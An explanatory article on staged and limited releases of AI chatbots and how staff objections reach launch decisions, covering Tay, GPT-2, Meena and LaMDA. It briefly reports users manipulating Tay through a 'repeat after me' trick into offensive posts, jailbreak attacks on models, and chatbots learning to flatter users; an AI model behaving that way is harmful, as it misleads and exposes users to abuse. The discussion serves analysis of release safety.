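# Limited and staged releases of AI chatbots, and staff objections to launch decisions

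## What a limited release is and how a staff objection reaches a decision

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Companies often give a new chatbot to a small group first, and sometimes they never offer it to the public. A limited release is one that reaches only some people or gives the public only part of what the model can do.

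In a staged release, the developer gives the model to increasingly large groups, or releases increasingly capable versions, and decides how to proceed after each stage. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. In a restricted release, the developer allows only selected users or uses and doesn't promise wider access.

Employees see a model before anyone else. Some test it, some write the risk assessment, and some use it at work and dislike the results. If they think a launch is a mistake, their objection has to reach someone with the authority to delay the launch, and it can change considerably before it gets there.

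### The scale of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. The first is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where users type into a page while the model runs on the developer's servers. The fourth is access through a programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The fifth is a downloadable model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) users can copy to their own machines. The sixth is a fully open system, which adds the remaining components, such as training data and code. Each move toward openness makes outside research and auditing easier and makes control harder.

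Solaiman treats whether access is "gated" or public as a separate question, since a developer can gate a web page, an API or a download. Chatbot companies use several kinds of gate, so a finer scale than gated or public is useful here.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees and the company's internal systems | Access, quickly and out of public view |
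| Trusted testers | Outside people or organizations that the company picks | Access, but not what testers have saved or passed on |
| Waitlist | Members of the public who sign up, in batches | Access, by closing accounts |
| Selected countries | People in the places the company allows | Access, by blocking a region |
| Paid tier | Subscribers | Access, with refunds and complaints |
| Programming interface | Customers who build the model into their own products | Access, though those products may stop working |
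| Full public access | Anyone who visits the site or opens the app | Access, in full public view |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing |

The order of the middle rows is only a convention, because a paid tier sold worldwide may reach far more people than a free service in one small country.

A developer can withdraw access to a model as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the operator of an API can monitor users, cap their requests and block them at any time. Even so, users keep the text they have already received, some share passwords or screens with people who have no access, and attackers can extract information about a model through its interface. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion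 in 2022, before it released the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says downloadable weights come with "no undo button". A developer can remove the files from hosting sites, which makes it harder for new users to get them, but everyone who already has a copy can go on running it unobserved and can strip out its protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and therefore lists tests in which evaluators deliberately retrain a model to be harmful before its release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. Early staff objections matter more for the same reason. A complaint made a week after launch can still lead to the withdrawal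 of a hosted model, but if the weights are downloadable, it can influence only the next model.

In the staff-only step, known as internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems already use the model, which carries its own risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

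A single line from closed to open also doesn't show that companies limit three separate things: who gets access, what the model may do, and when each stage begins. They limit access through invitations, age rules, country blocks, prices and licenses. They limit what the model may do by filtering content, capping the number of requests, giving fixed replies to high-risk questions and leaving out functions. OpenAI's original API for GPT-3, for example, let customers query the model but not fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data. Companies limit timing by leaving an interval between stages, during which the developer is supposed to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Solaiman found no standard length for that interval and wrote that substantial research generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

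A developer can combine limits on audience, functions and timing. One software developer whom Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* proposed publishing research papers first, then opening an API, and finally releasing the weights, which would change the audience and the available functions at each stage. A company can also open a chatbot to everyone but call it a research preview, which marks the release as an experiment the company wants to learn from. Some developers follow a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models to the public to find and fix problems through real use. An employee who asks for a delay may therefore get a filter or a label instead, and whether that addresses the objection depends on what the objection was.

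### Hallucination and harmful output

Objections to chatbots usually concern what they produce, such as hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek named a group-buying scheme. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know.

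Harmful output is a reply that could injure, abuse, mislead or help someone do harm, whether or not it is true. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT gave him harmful advice and instructions in many separate chats over months. Harmful output overlaps only partly with hallucination. A wrong medical dose is both, but accurate instructions for a crime are harmful and contain no hallucination, so making a model more truthful does not prevent them.

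Hallucination begins with the training objective. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model can produce a plausible date even if the real one appeared once or never in that text. Any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier must often be wrong about facts that have no pattern. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts after the first phase of training, even if the data contain no mistakes.

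Later training reduces the problem, but most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made many fewer errors. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and withholds the answer if the two versions disagree. This reduced both errors and correct answers. A team that makes its chatbot more careful may therefore have to defend a lower headline score just before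 launch.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Developers can and do lower the error rate on the questions people really ask, but the proof means that nobody reviewing a launch can reasonably demand zero errors. Reviewers have to decide how many errors are tolerable, and in which uses.

Harmful output has other causes too. The training text contains dangerous knowledge and plenty of abuse, and filtering it is expensive and error-prone because whether a passage is harmful can depend on context. Developers then adjust the model using human ratings, but raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the chatbot may learn to flatter users rather than tell them the truth. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps, but users find ways around it. Ziosi and colleagues mention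 a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behavior.

### From a tester's report to an executive's decision

An imaginary company plans to open a chatbot to subscribers in three weeks. A tester asks it fifty times for the safe dose of a common painkiller for a small child. In four of the replies, the chatbot confidently gives the adult dose. The tester files a report and recommends a delay.

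The report can get lost before anyone with authority reads it. A colleague who sorts incoming reports may close it as a duplicate or mark it as a known issue for the next version. The problem may also never be reported. Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail, depends heavily on the skill of the people doing it, and Ziosi and colleagues find that it regularly misses failures before deployment. Some employees keep quiet to protect themselves. Solaiman, writing about Google, warned that conflicts of interest can prevent internal critics from sharing their findings or get them fired.

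The report may then reach the launch review, the company's formal check of a product's risks before release. In standard risk management, reviewers compare the risks with criteria that the organization set in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the team reduces it and the reviewers assess it again. The company launches the product only once the remaining risk is acceptable; otherwise it holds the product back, or recalls it if it is already out. The reviewers may also receive a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes the safety case itself, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that it cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

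An objection is most likely to be softened here. "Gives adult doses for small children" may become "occasional inaccuracy on health topics" in a summary for managers. Four bad answers barely change an average over thousands of good ones. The product team may add a filter for questions about medicines, and the reviewers may accept it without repeating the tester's fifty questions. Developers' safety frameworks (their published rules tying dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions) do little to prevent this, because they often leave it unclear how separate risks add up and whether one unacceptable risk should stop a whole release.

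Suppose the reviewers still conclude that the chatbot is not ready. If their role is advisory, the executive in charge may have to read the finding but can then weigh it against revenue, rivals and an announced launch date. If they have a veto, the power to stop a launch, the chatbot stays at its current stage until they agree. An override is a decision by someone with authority to launch despite a reviewer's negative finding. Google's 2023 launch of its chatbot Bard is an alleged, and disputed, example. The executive may also uphold the objection, wholly or in part, by delaying the launch entirely, keeping the chatbot with trusted testers for another month, or launching on time with the chatbot blocked from answering questions about doses.

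Written rules sometimes show who makes the decision. According to the summary of company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compiled, the chipmaker NVIDIA requires approval from a business unit leader for models at the second-highest of its five risk levels, and from an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee, at the highest. So at the second-highest level, the person who can refuse is a manager who may well want the product to ship. Under the South Korean company Naver's framework, if the company has identified a risk, it may open a system only to authorized users or withhold it until further safety measures are in place. Rules like these amount to a veto only if nobody higher up can waive them, which outsiders can rarely check. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, and no standardized external audit exists.

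### Why companies limit a release, and why the reason is hard to see

Companies have at least five motives for holding a chatbot back. One is to prevent harm to users or other people. Another is to protect their reputation, since a single offensive or foolish reply can spread widely with the company's name on it. A third is legal compliance. Rules on personal data, copyright and minors differ between countries, and a company may prefer to stay out of a market until its lawyers are satisfied.

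Computing cost is another reason to limit a release. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, at its original precision takes at least $300,000 worth of processors, not counting the servers, and a popular chatbot needs many copies. The last motive is marketing. A waitlist makes a product look scarce, and calling a model too powerful to release advertises its power. Competition pushes companies the other way, toward faster deployment and wider access.

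Outsiders see a limit and the company's explanation of it, but the same limit often serves several purposes. A cap on requests, as Solaiman notes, hinders people who want to generate harmful material in bulk, and it also keeps the servers from overloading. A waitlist does both and adds some publicity. Companies seldom publish the reasoning that would show which purposes they had in mind. Solaiman and colleagues write that release decision processes are "rarely if ever shared". A company may also have several motives at once, and a limit imposed because processors are scarce still prevents some misuse.

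A company's behavior over time is better evidence of why it limited a release than its announcement. Its appeal to safety is easier to believe if it names a hazard, a test for it and the result that would justify wider access. If it widens access as soon as new processors arrive, without changing the safeguards, cost was probably the real constraint. Staff objections are also valuable evidence because they can reveal what reviewers recommended before the company settled on a public explanation. But they need careful reading, since an employee may have seen only part of the decision and may have a personal stake in how it looks.

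## 2016 to 2019: Tay, GPT-2 and the first case for releasing in stages

In 2016 Microsoft opened its chatbot Tay to everyone on Twitter and took it offline within a day. In 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months and studied the risks as it went.

### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its search engine unit, Bing, launched the chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated how a 19-year-old American woman might write and learned from its exchanges with users. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence because its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident.

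Microsoft had also tested the new bot. Its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. On some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014, Tay gave only prepared answers. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it released Tay on Twitter to reach a much larger group of users.

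Some of those users soon discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. Many of its worst tweets came from this "repeat after me" function, but not all. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee called it an attack on a vulnerability and took responsibility for not foreseeing it. Dave Lee of the BBC pointed out in *Tay* that Peter Lee didn't explain the vulnerability. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft's testers had never tried the repeat function or had tried it and thought it harmless.

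A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it. The bot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its more than 200,000 followers several times a second. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, in December.

### How much a small test can miss

Even a careful test can miss a rare failure. Suppose that one chatbot conversation in 100,000, at random, goes badly wrong. A company that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no failures.

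The company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, if reviewers recognize every bad conversation. If they notice only half, it needs about 600,000. After launch, at 100 million conversations a day, the same defect produces about 1,000 cases daily.

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials at a failure rate *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and it falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Ten thousand conversations without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 30,000 failures a day.

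The rule assumes that test conversations resemble later ones and that failures occur at random. Tay's attackers violated both assumptions. If one tweet in 100,000 had failed at random, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about one bad one. Instead, people looked for an input that worked and used it repeatedly. If no ordinary tester types "repeat after me" followed by a slur, a million clean test conversations don't show how the bot will respond to it. Once a trick works nearly every time, the failure rate depends mostly on how many users try it.

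A company can look for such tricks before launch by red-teaming the chatbot. The number of different attacks testers try matters more than the number of conversations they hold. Opening the chatbot to a few thousand strangers may also attract some attackers while the audience is small, although others can wait for the full launch.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 continued whatever passage a user typed and had no training in conversation, so it wasn't a chatbot in the usual sense. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages. On subjects common in that text, such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable passages about half the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to impersonate others and to mass-produce misleading news, abuse and spam, so the company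 published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, so the release was restricted but not yet staged. It adopted staged release in May, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recounts.

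| 2019 | Model released | Share of full size | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published a technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; gave partners the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | Half | Published a report and a model-sharing agreement |
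| November | 1.5 billion | All | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

The partners had the full model months before the public did, which mattered because tests on a small model may not show what a larger one can do. By August four universities and institutes were studying it: Cornell looked at whether readers believed its text, the Middlebury Institute at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at whether its text could still be detected after the model was trained further.

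### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI reported in August that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the result measures what someone can do with GPT-2's help. The model's unselected text might have seemed less credible. OpenAI said the finding made it more cautious about releasing language models.

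In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version. Because the last step added only 0.19 points, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model. But the researchers surveyed people about each model on a different date, according to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), an article on the Cornell experiments. A gap as small as 0.19 may partly reflect who happened to answer on which day. Comparing each model only with the one before it can also obscure a large total increase made up of several small ones.

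Detecting generated text was harder. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

For example, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector also helped people who wanted to evade it.

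The evidence on misuse was mixed. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. In nine months, however, OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, only some discussion of its potential for spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). That is weak reassurance, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the model after downloading it, and the company said that it could not be aware of all threats.

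OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the full model. But none of its announcements named a credibility score or detection rate that would stop the next stage. In November it released the full model despite the weak detection and the propaganda results, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. This makes it hard to know what result, if any, would have led OpenAI to stop.

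### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most developers of similar models were also holding back their largest versions. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator. Connor Leahy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter imitation of GPT-2 by himself and also decided not to release it. In *Addendum* he admitted to rookie mistakes in evaluating it, such as letting training and test data mix, but he thought its exact power mattered little to the larger question.

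In late August, two master's students at Brown University released a full-size version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that they had adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had voted up. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard text collections they tried. Neither student had previous experience in language modeling, so they reasoned that many others could do the same. They also reasoned that defenders needed large models to recognize machine-written text.

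After the students' release, the last two months of OpenAI's schedule offered much less protection, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could now download one. A voluntary delay lasts only until the least cautious group capable of building the model publishes it. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes new interest in the students' training data after chatbots became popular.

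Still, six months passed before anyone released a full-size copy. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, had written in February that any of dozens of laboratories could be expected to produce work like GPT-2 within a month or two. He was probably right that many could do it, but those that published took longer, and some chose not to publish. OpenAI can take credit for some of that delay, though nobody knows how long the others would have waited if it had released everything at once.

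### Was it publicity?

Critics had accused OpenAI of seeking attention almost as soon as it announced the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no reason for the secrecy except media hype. François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait.

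OpenAI's handling of the press gave its critics some support. The EFF, a digital rights organization, objected that a few journalists had been given access to the full model before publication. The journalists had agreed to hold their stories until a set time, so the articles appeared together, many under headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, said no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

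OpenAI replied that it wasn't sure GPT-2 was safe, but had never meant to present it as known to be dangerous. It was concerned about text generators in general. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made a broader defense in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). He argued that the people who designed Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy, and that society was now suffering the consequences. Jack Clark, the policy director, later told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

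The press arrangements show that OpenAI wanted coverage, but its concern could still have been sincere, and Lipton thought there was some truth on both sides. OpenAI named specific hazards, took damaging criticism and did the studies it had promised, which suggests that the decision was not purely a stunt. But it didn't say what result would stop a release, which makes a stunt more plausible.

Other critics accepted that OpenAI was sincere but argued that its approach didn't work. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that it slowed researchers down without any real long-term benefit to safety. The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued for full release because people adapt to a technology once they know about it, as they learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop arrived. That argument depends on how quickly people adapt, and the Cornell results suggest that many readers had not yet adapted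 in 2019.

Clark became more doubtful about prediction. In a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that even people with the right idea about the future are unlikely to get the timing right. He warned against using imagined risks to justify current policy but stood by OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

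### When a stage is worth the delay

A simple test compares the harm that a release stage can prevent with the cost of the delay. The stage pays when

**chance of a serious defect × chance the stage finds it × share of users not yet exposed × harm > cost of delay**

Harm here means the total damage if the defect reached every user, and finding a defect counts only if the company then fixes it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company plans to offer a chatbot to a million people and considers giving it to 10,000 of them for four weeks first. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a defect that appears in one conversation in 100,000 and would eventually do $50 million of damage. If each tester holds five conversations, the 50,000 conversations give a 39% chance of seeing the defect at least once, if it exists. The other 99% of users are not yet exposed. The stage is therefore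 worth 0.10 × 0.39 × 0.99 × $50 million, or about $1.9 million. If four weeks of delay cost $1.2 million, the company should run the four-week stage first.

If each tester holds only one conversation, the chance of finding the defect drops to about 10%. The stage is then worth about $0.5 million, which is less than the delay costs. The company would do better to recruit more active testers, or people who know how to attack a chatbot, than to run the same weak test for longer.

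Testers also have to report what they find, but auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A developer may also pick testers whose uses resemble its own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access.

The formula fits GPT-2 less well than it fits a hosted chatbot. GPT-2's main danger was that it wrote convincing text, which was what it was built to do, so OpenAI couldn't fix the model and had to hope that others would use the time to prepare countermeasures. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model delayed those countermeasures more than it delayed replication. After he and his colleagues published their version, the share of people without access to a comparable model fell almost to zero, so waiting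 longer offered almost no protection.

The formula also leaves out the value of setting a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that people might now consider the option for future projects. Google, however, refused a GPT-2-style release for its chatbot Meena.

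The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. In the example, if the company would bear only $20 million of the $50 million in damage, the stage is worth less than $0.8 million to it, and an executive who considers only the company's losses will launch at once. An employee who also counts harm to others will object, even if the employee and the executive agree on every probability.

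## 2020 to 2022: Google keeps Meena and LaMDA from the public

In January 2020, two months after OpenAI released the last and largest version of GPT-2, researchers at Google announced a chatbot called Meena but did not let the public try it. Google then built a larger successor, LaMDA, and kept it from the public until August 2022. The engineers who had built the chatbot wanted to release it, but Google's executives refused. In other disputes over launches, the employees who object usually want to slow the launch down.

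### Meena and its score

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To compare it with other chatbots, they had people chat with each one about anything they liked. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, if someone writes "I love tennis", a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific, while "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations.

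The researchers added the second question because a very dull chatbot can do well on the first. They wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. But none of the trivial program's replies were specific, so its final score, the average of the two percentages, was only 35%.

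Meena scored 79%, and people talking to each other scored 86%. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation five times, scored 56%, although the researchers tested the version on its public website rather than the one that had competed. People lost most of their points for vagueness, because 97% of their replies made sense but only 75% were specific.

A high score was weak evidence that a chatbot's statements were true. Raters were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but they relied on common sense and didn't look anything up. In one test conversation about favorite islands, the basic version of Meena replied that it had been to Fiji once and that it was the most beautiful place it had ever been. The raters marked this false reply as both sensible and specific.

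Like most tests of language models, the scoring rewards guessing. "I don't know" gets half the available credit, while an invented, specific answer gets full credit, or none if the rater catches the error. Inventing an answer therefore scores higher on average whenever raters would miss the error more than half the time. Google trained Meena only to predict the next piece of text, so the scoring didn't cause it to invent answers. But the scoring could rank a chatbot that confidently invents answers above a more honest one.

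Neither question was about harm, and an insult can be both sensible and specific. In tests of the full version, a separate program removed potentially sensitive or toxic replies before anyone saw them, so the score doesn't show how often Meena generated them. Adiwardana and colleagues also gave nobody an incentive to attack the chatbot the way users had attacked Tay in 2016.

In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that they weren't releasing a demo of Meena because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. They left factual accuracy to later work. They were still considering releasing the trained model to help other researchers, which would be harder to reverse than a demo. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called the decision to vet the chatbot first "probably a good thing" and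 pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

### Measuring safety and groundedness in LaMDA

The team gave its chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described versions with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. They still evaluated whether replies made sense and were specific, and added whether they were interesting. They measured safety and factual support separately.

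The researchers wrote safety rules for LaMDA. It should never create a risk of harm, for example by giving medical or financial advice. It should also never demean people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, or spread harmful misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. Participants held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary, some covered sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried to make it break the rules.

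Three raters judged each reply. It counted as safe if, for every rule on the list, at least two of them found no violation. A reply could therefore count as safe even if all three raters objected to it, as long as each saw a different violation, such as medical advice, a slur or misinformation.

For factual support, the researchers measured groundedness:

**groundedness = replies with factual claims that authoritative sources support ÷ all replies with factual claims**

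Small talk doesn't affect this figure because a reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no factual claim. Three raters judged each reply, and the majority decided. The raters ignored claims the chatbot made about an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week, so Meena's trip to Fiji would probably not have counted against it. Groundedness differs from truth, since a source can be wrong and an unsupported claim can be right.

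Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, first training it to predict how raters would label a reply. LaMDA could then write several possible replies, discard any with a low predicted safety score, and choose the best of the rest. Next, they trained it to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his active years. LaMDA ran two searches, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with the fact that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement, adding a link.

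| Largest model | Safe replies | Grounded replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88% | 57.9% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| After also learning to use search | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning cut unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%. Model size had much less effect. Before fine-tuning, the 137-billion-parameter model scored only about three points higher on safety than a 2-billion-parameter one, while fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score by nine points. A company can't count on a larger model to be much safer unless the developer also trains it on people's ratings of its replies.

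Even the best version of LaMDA gave an unsafe reply about once in 21 attempts, and more than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support. The safety test used conversations meant to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer unsafe replies, though a determined crowd like Tay's might have seen more. LaMDA could get a fact right and then contradict it. It told one user twice that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks.

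Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their participants found only common problems. They had recruited only people in the United States, and their measure missed harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. Because they combined all the safety rules into one score, a mildly rude reply counted as much as dangerous instructions. They described LaMDA as a recipe for later products rather than a finished product.

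### The builders' case for release

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer, who joined the project after Meena, helped develop the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, describes their campaign to release the chatbot. Much of the account comes from unnamed people, and both men declined to be interviewed.

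De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionize how people searched the internet and used computers. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into the voice-controlled Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo.

The Meena team had proposed a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

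The team in charge of Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, experimented with having LaMDA answer users' questions. Executives still didn't allow a public demo. Yet Google had named Assistant in May 2021 as one of the products it hoped to make more conversational, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*.

That same month, chief executive Sundar Pichai showed two recorded conversations with LaMDA at Google's annual conference. LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other. Pichai admitted that it sometimes gave nonsensical replies, according to VentureBeat's *Google demos LaMDA a next generation AI for dialogue*. But using recordings let Google show what LaMDA did well without letting anyone else look for its weaknesses.

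When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters. Shazeer later said in a video interview that they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

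Current and former employees told the Journal that years of controversy over AI had left Google's executives worried that a public demo could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising business. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a startup would have had much less to lose from a bad reply. Google said that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day, and that it had to be more thoughtful than smaller companies. Both explanations can be true, since a false answer in Assistant could hurt users as well as Google.

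LaMDA's published results support keeping it out of Assistant, because at the measured rate about 268,000 of every million factual replies would be unsupported. The results are a weaker reason for refusing access to outside researchers, who would have known they were testing an experimental system and might have found rare failures that Google's participants missed. The results also date from 2022, after De Freitas and Shazeer had left, so they don't show how well earlier versions performed when executives rejected them.

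Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feeling. He said Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published conversations with LaMDA. It said his concerns lacked merit and his disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. Google did announce a limited LaMDA app at the conference, so if Lemoine is right, the abandoned plan was presumably for a broader release.

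### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, partly in response to an employee backlash against Project Maven, a military contract to identify potential drone targets. The principles, which executives later cited against the chatbot's builders, included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

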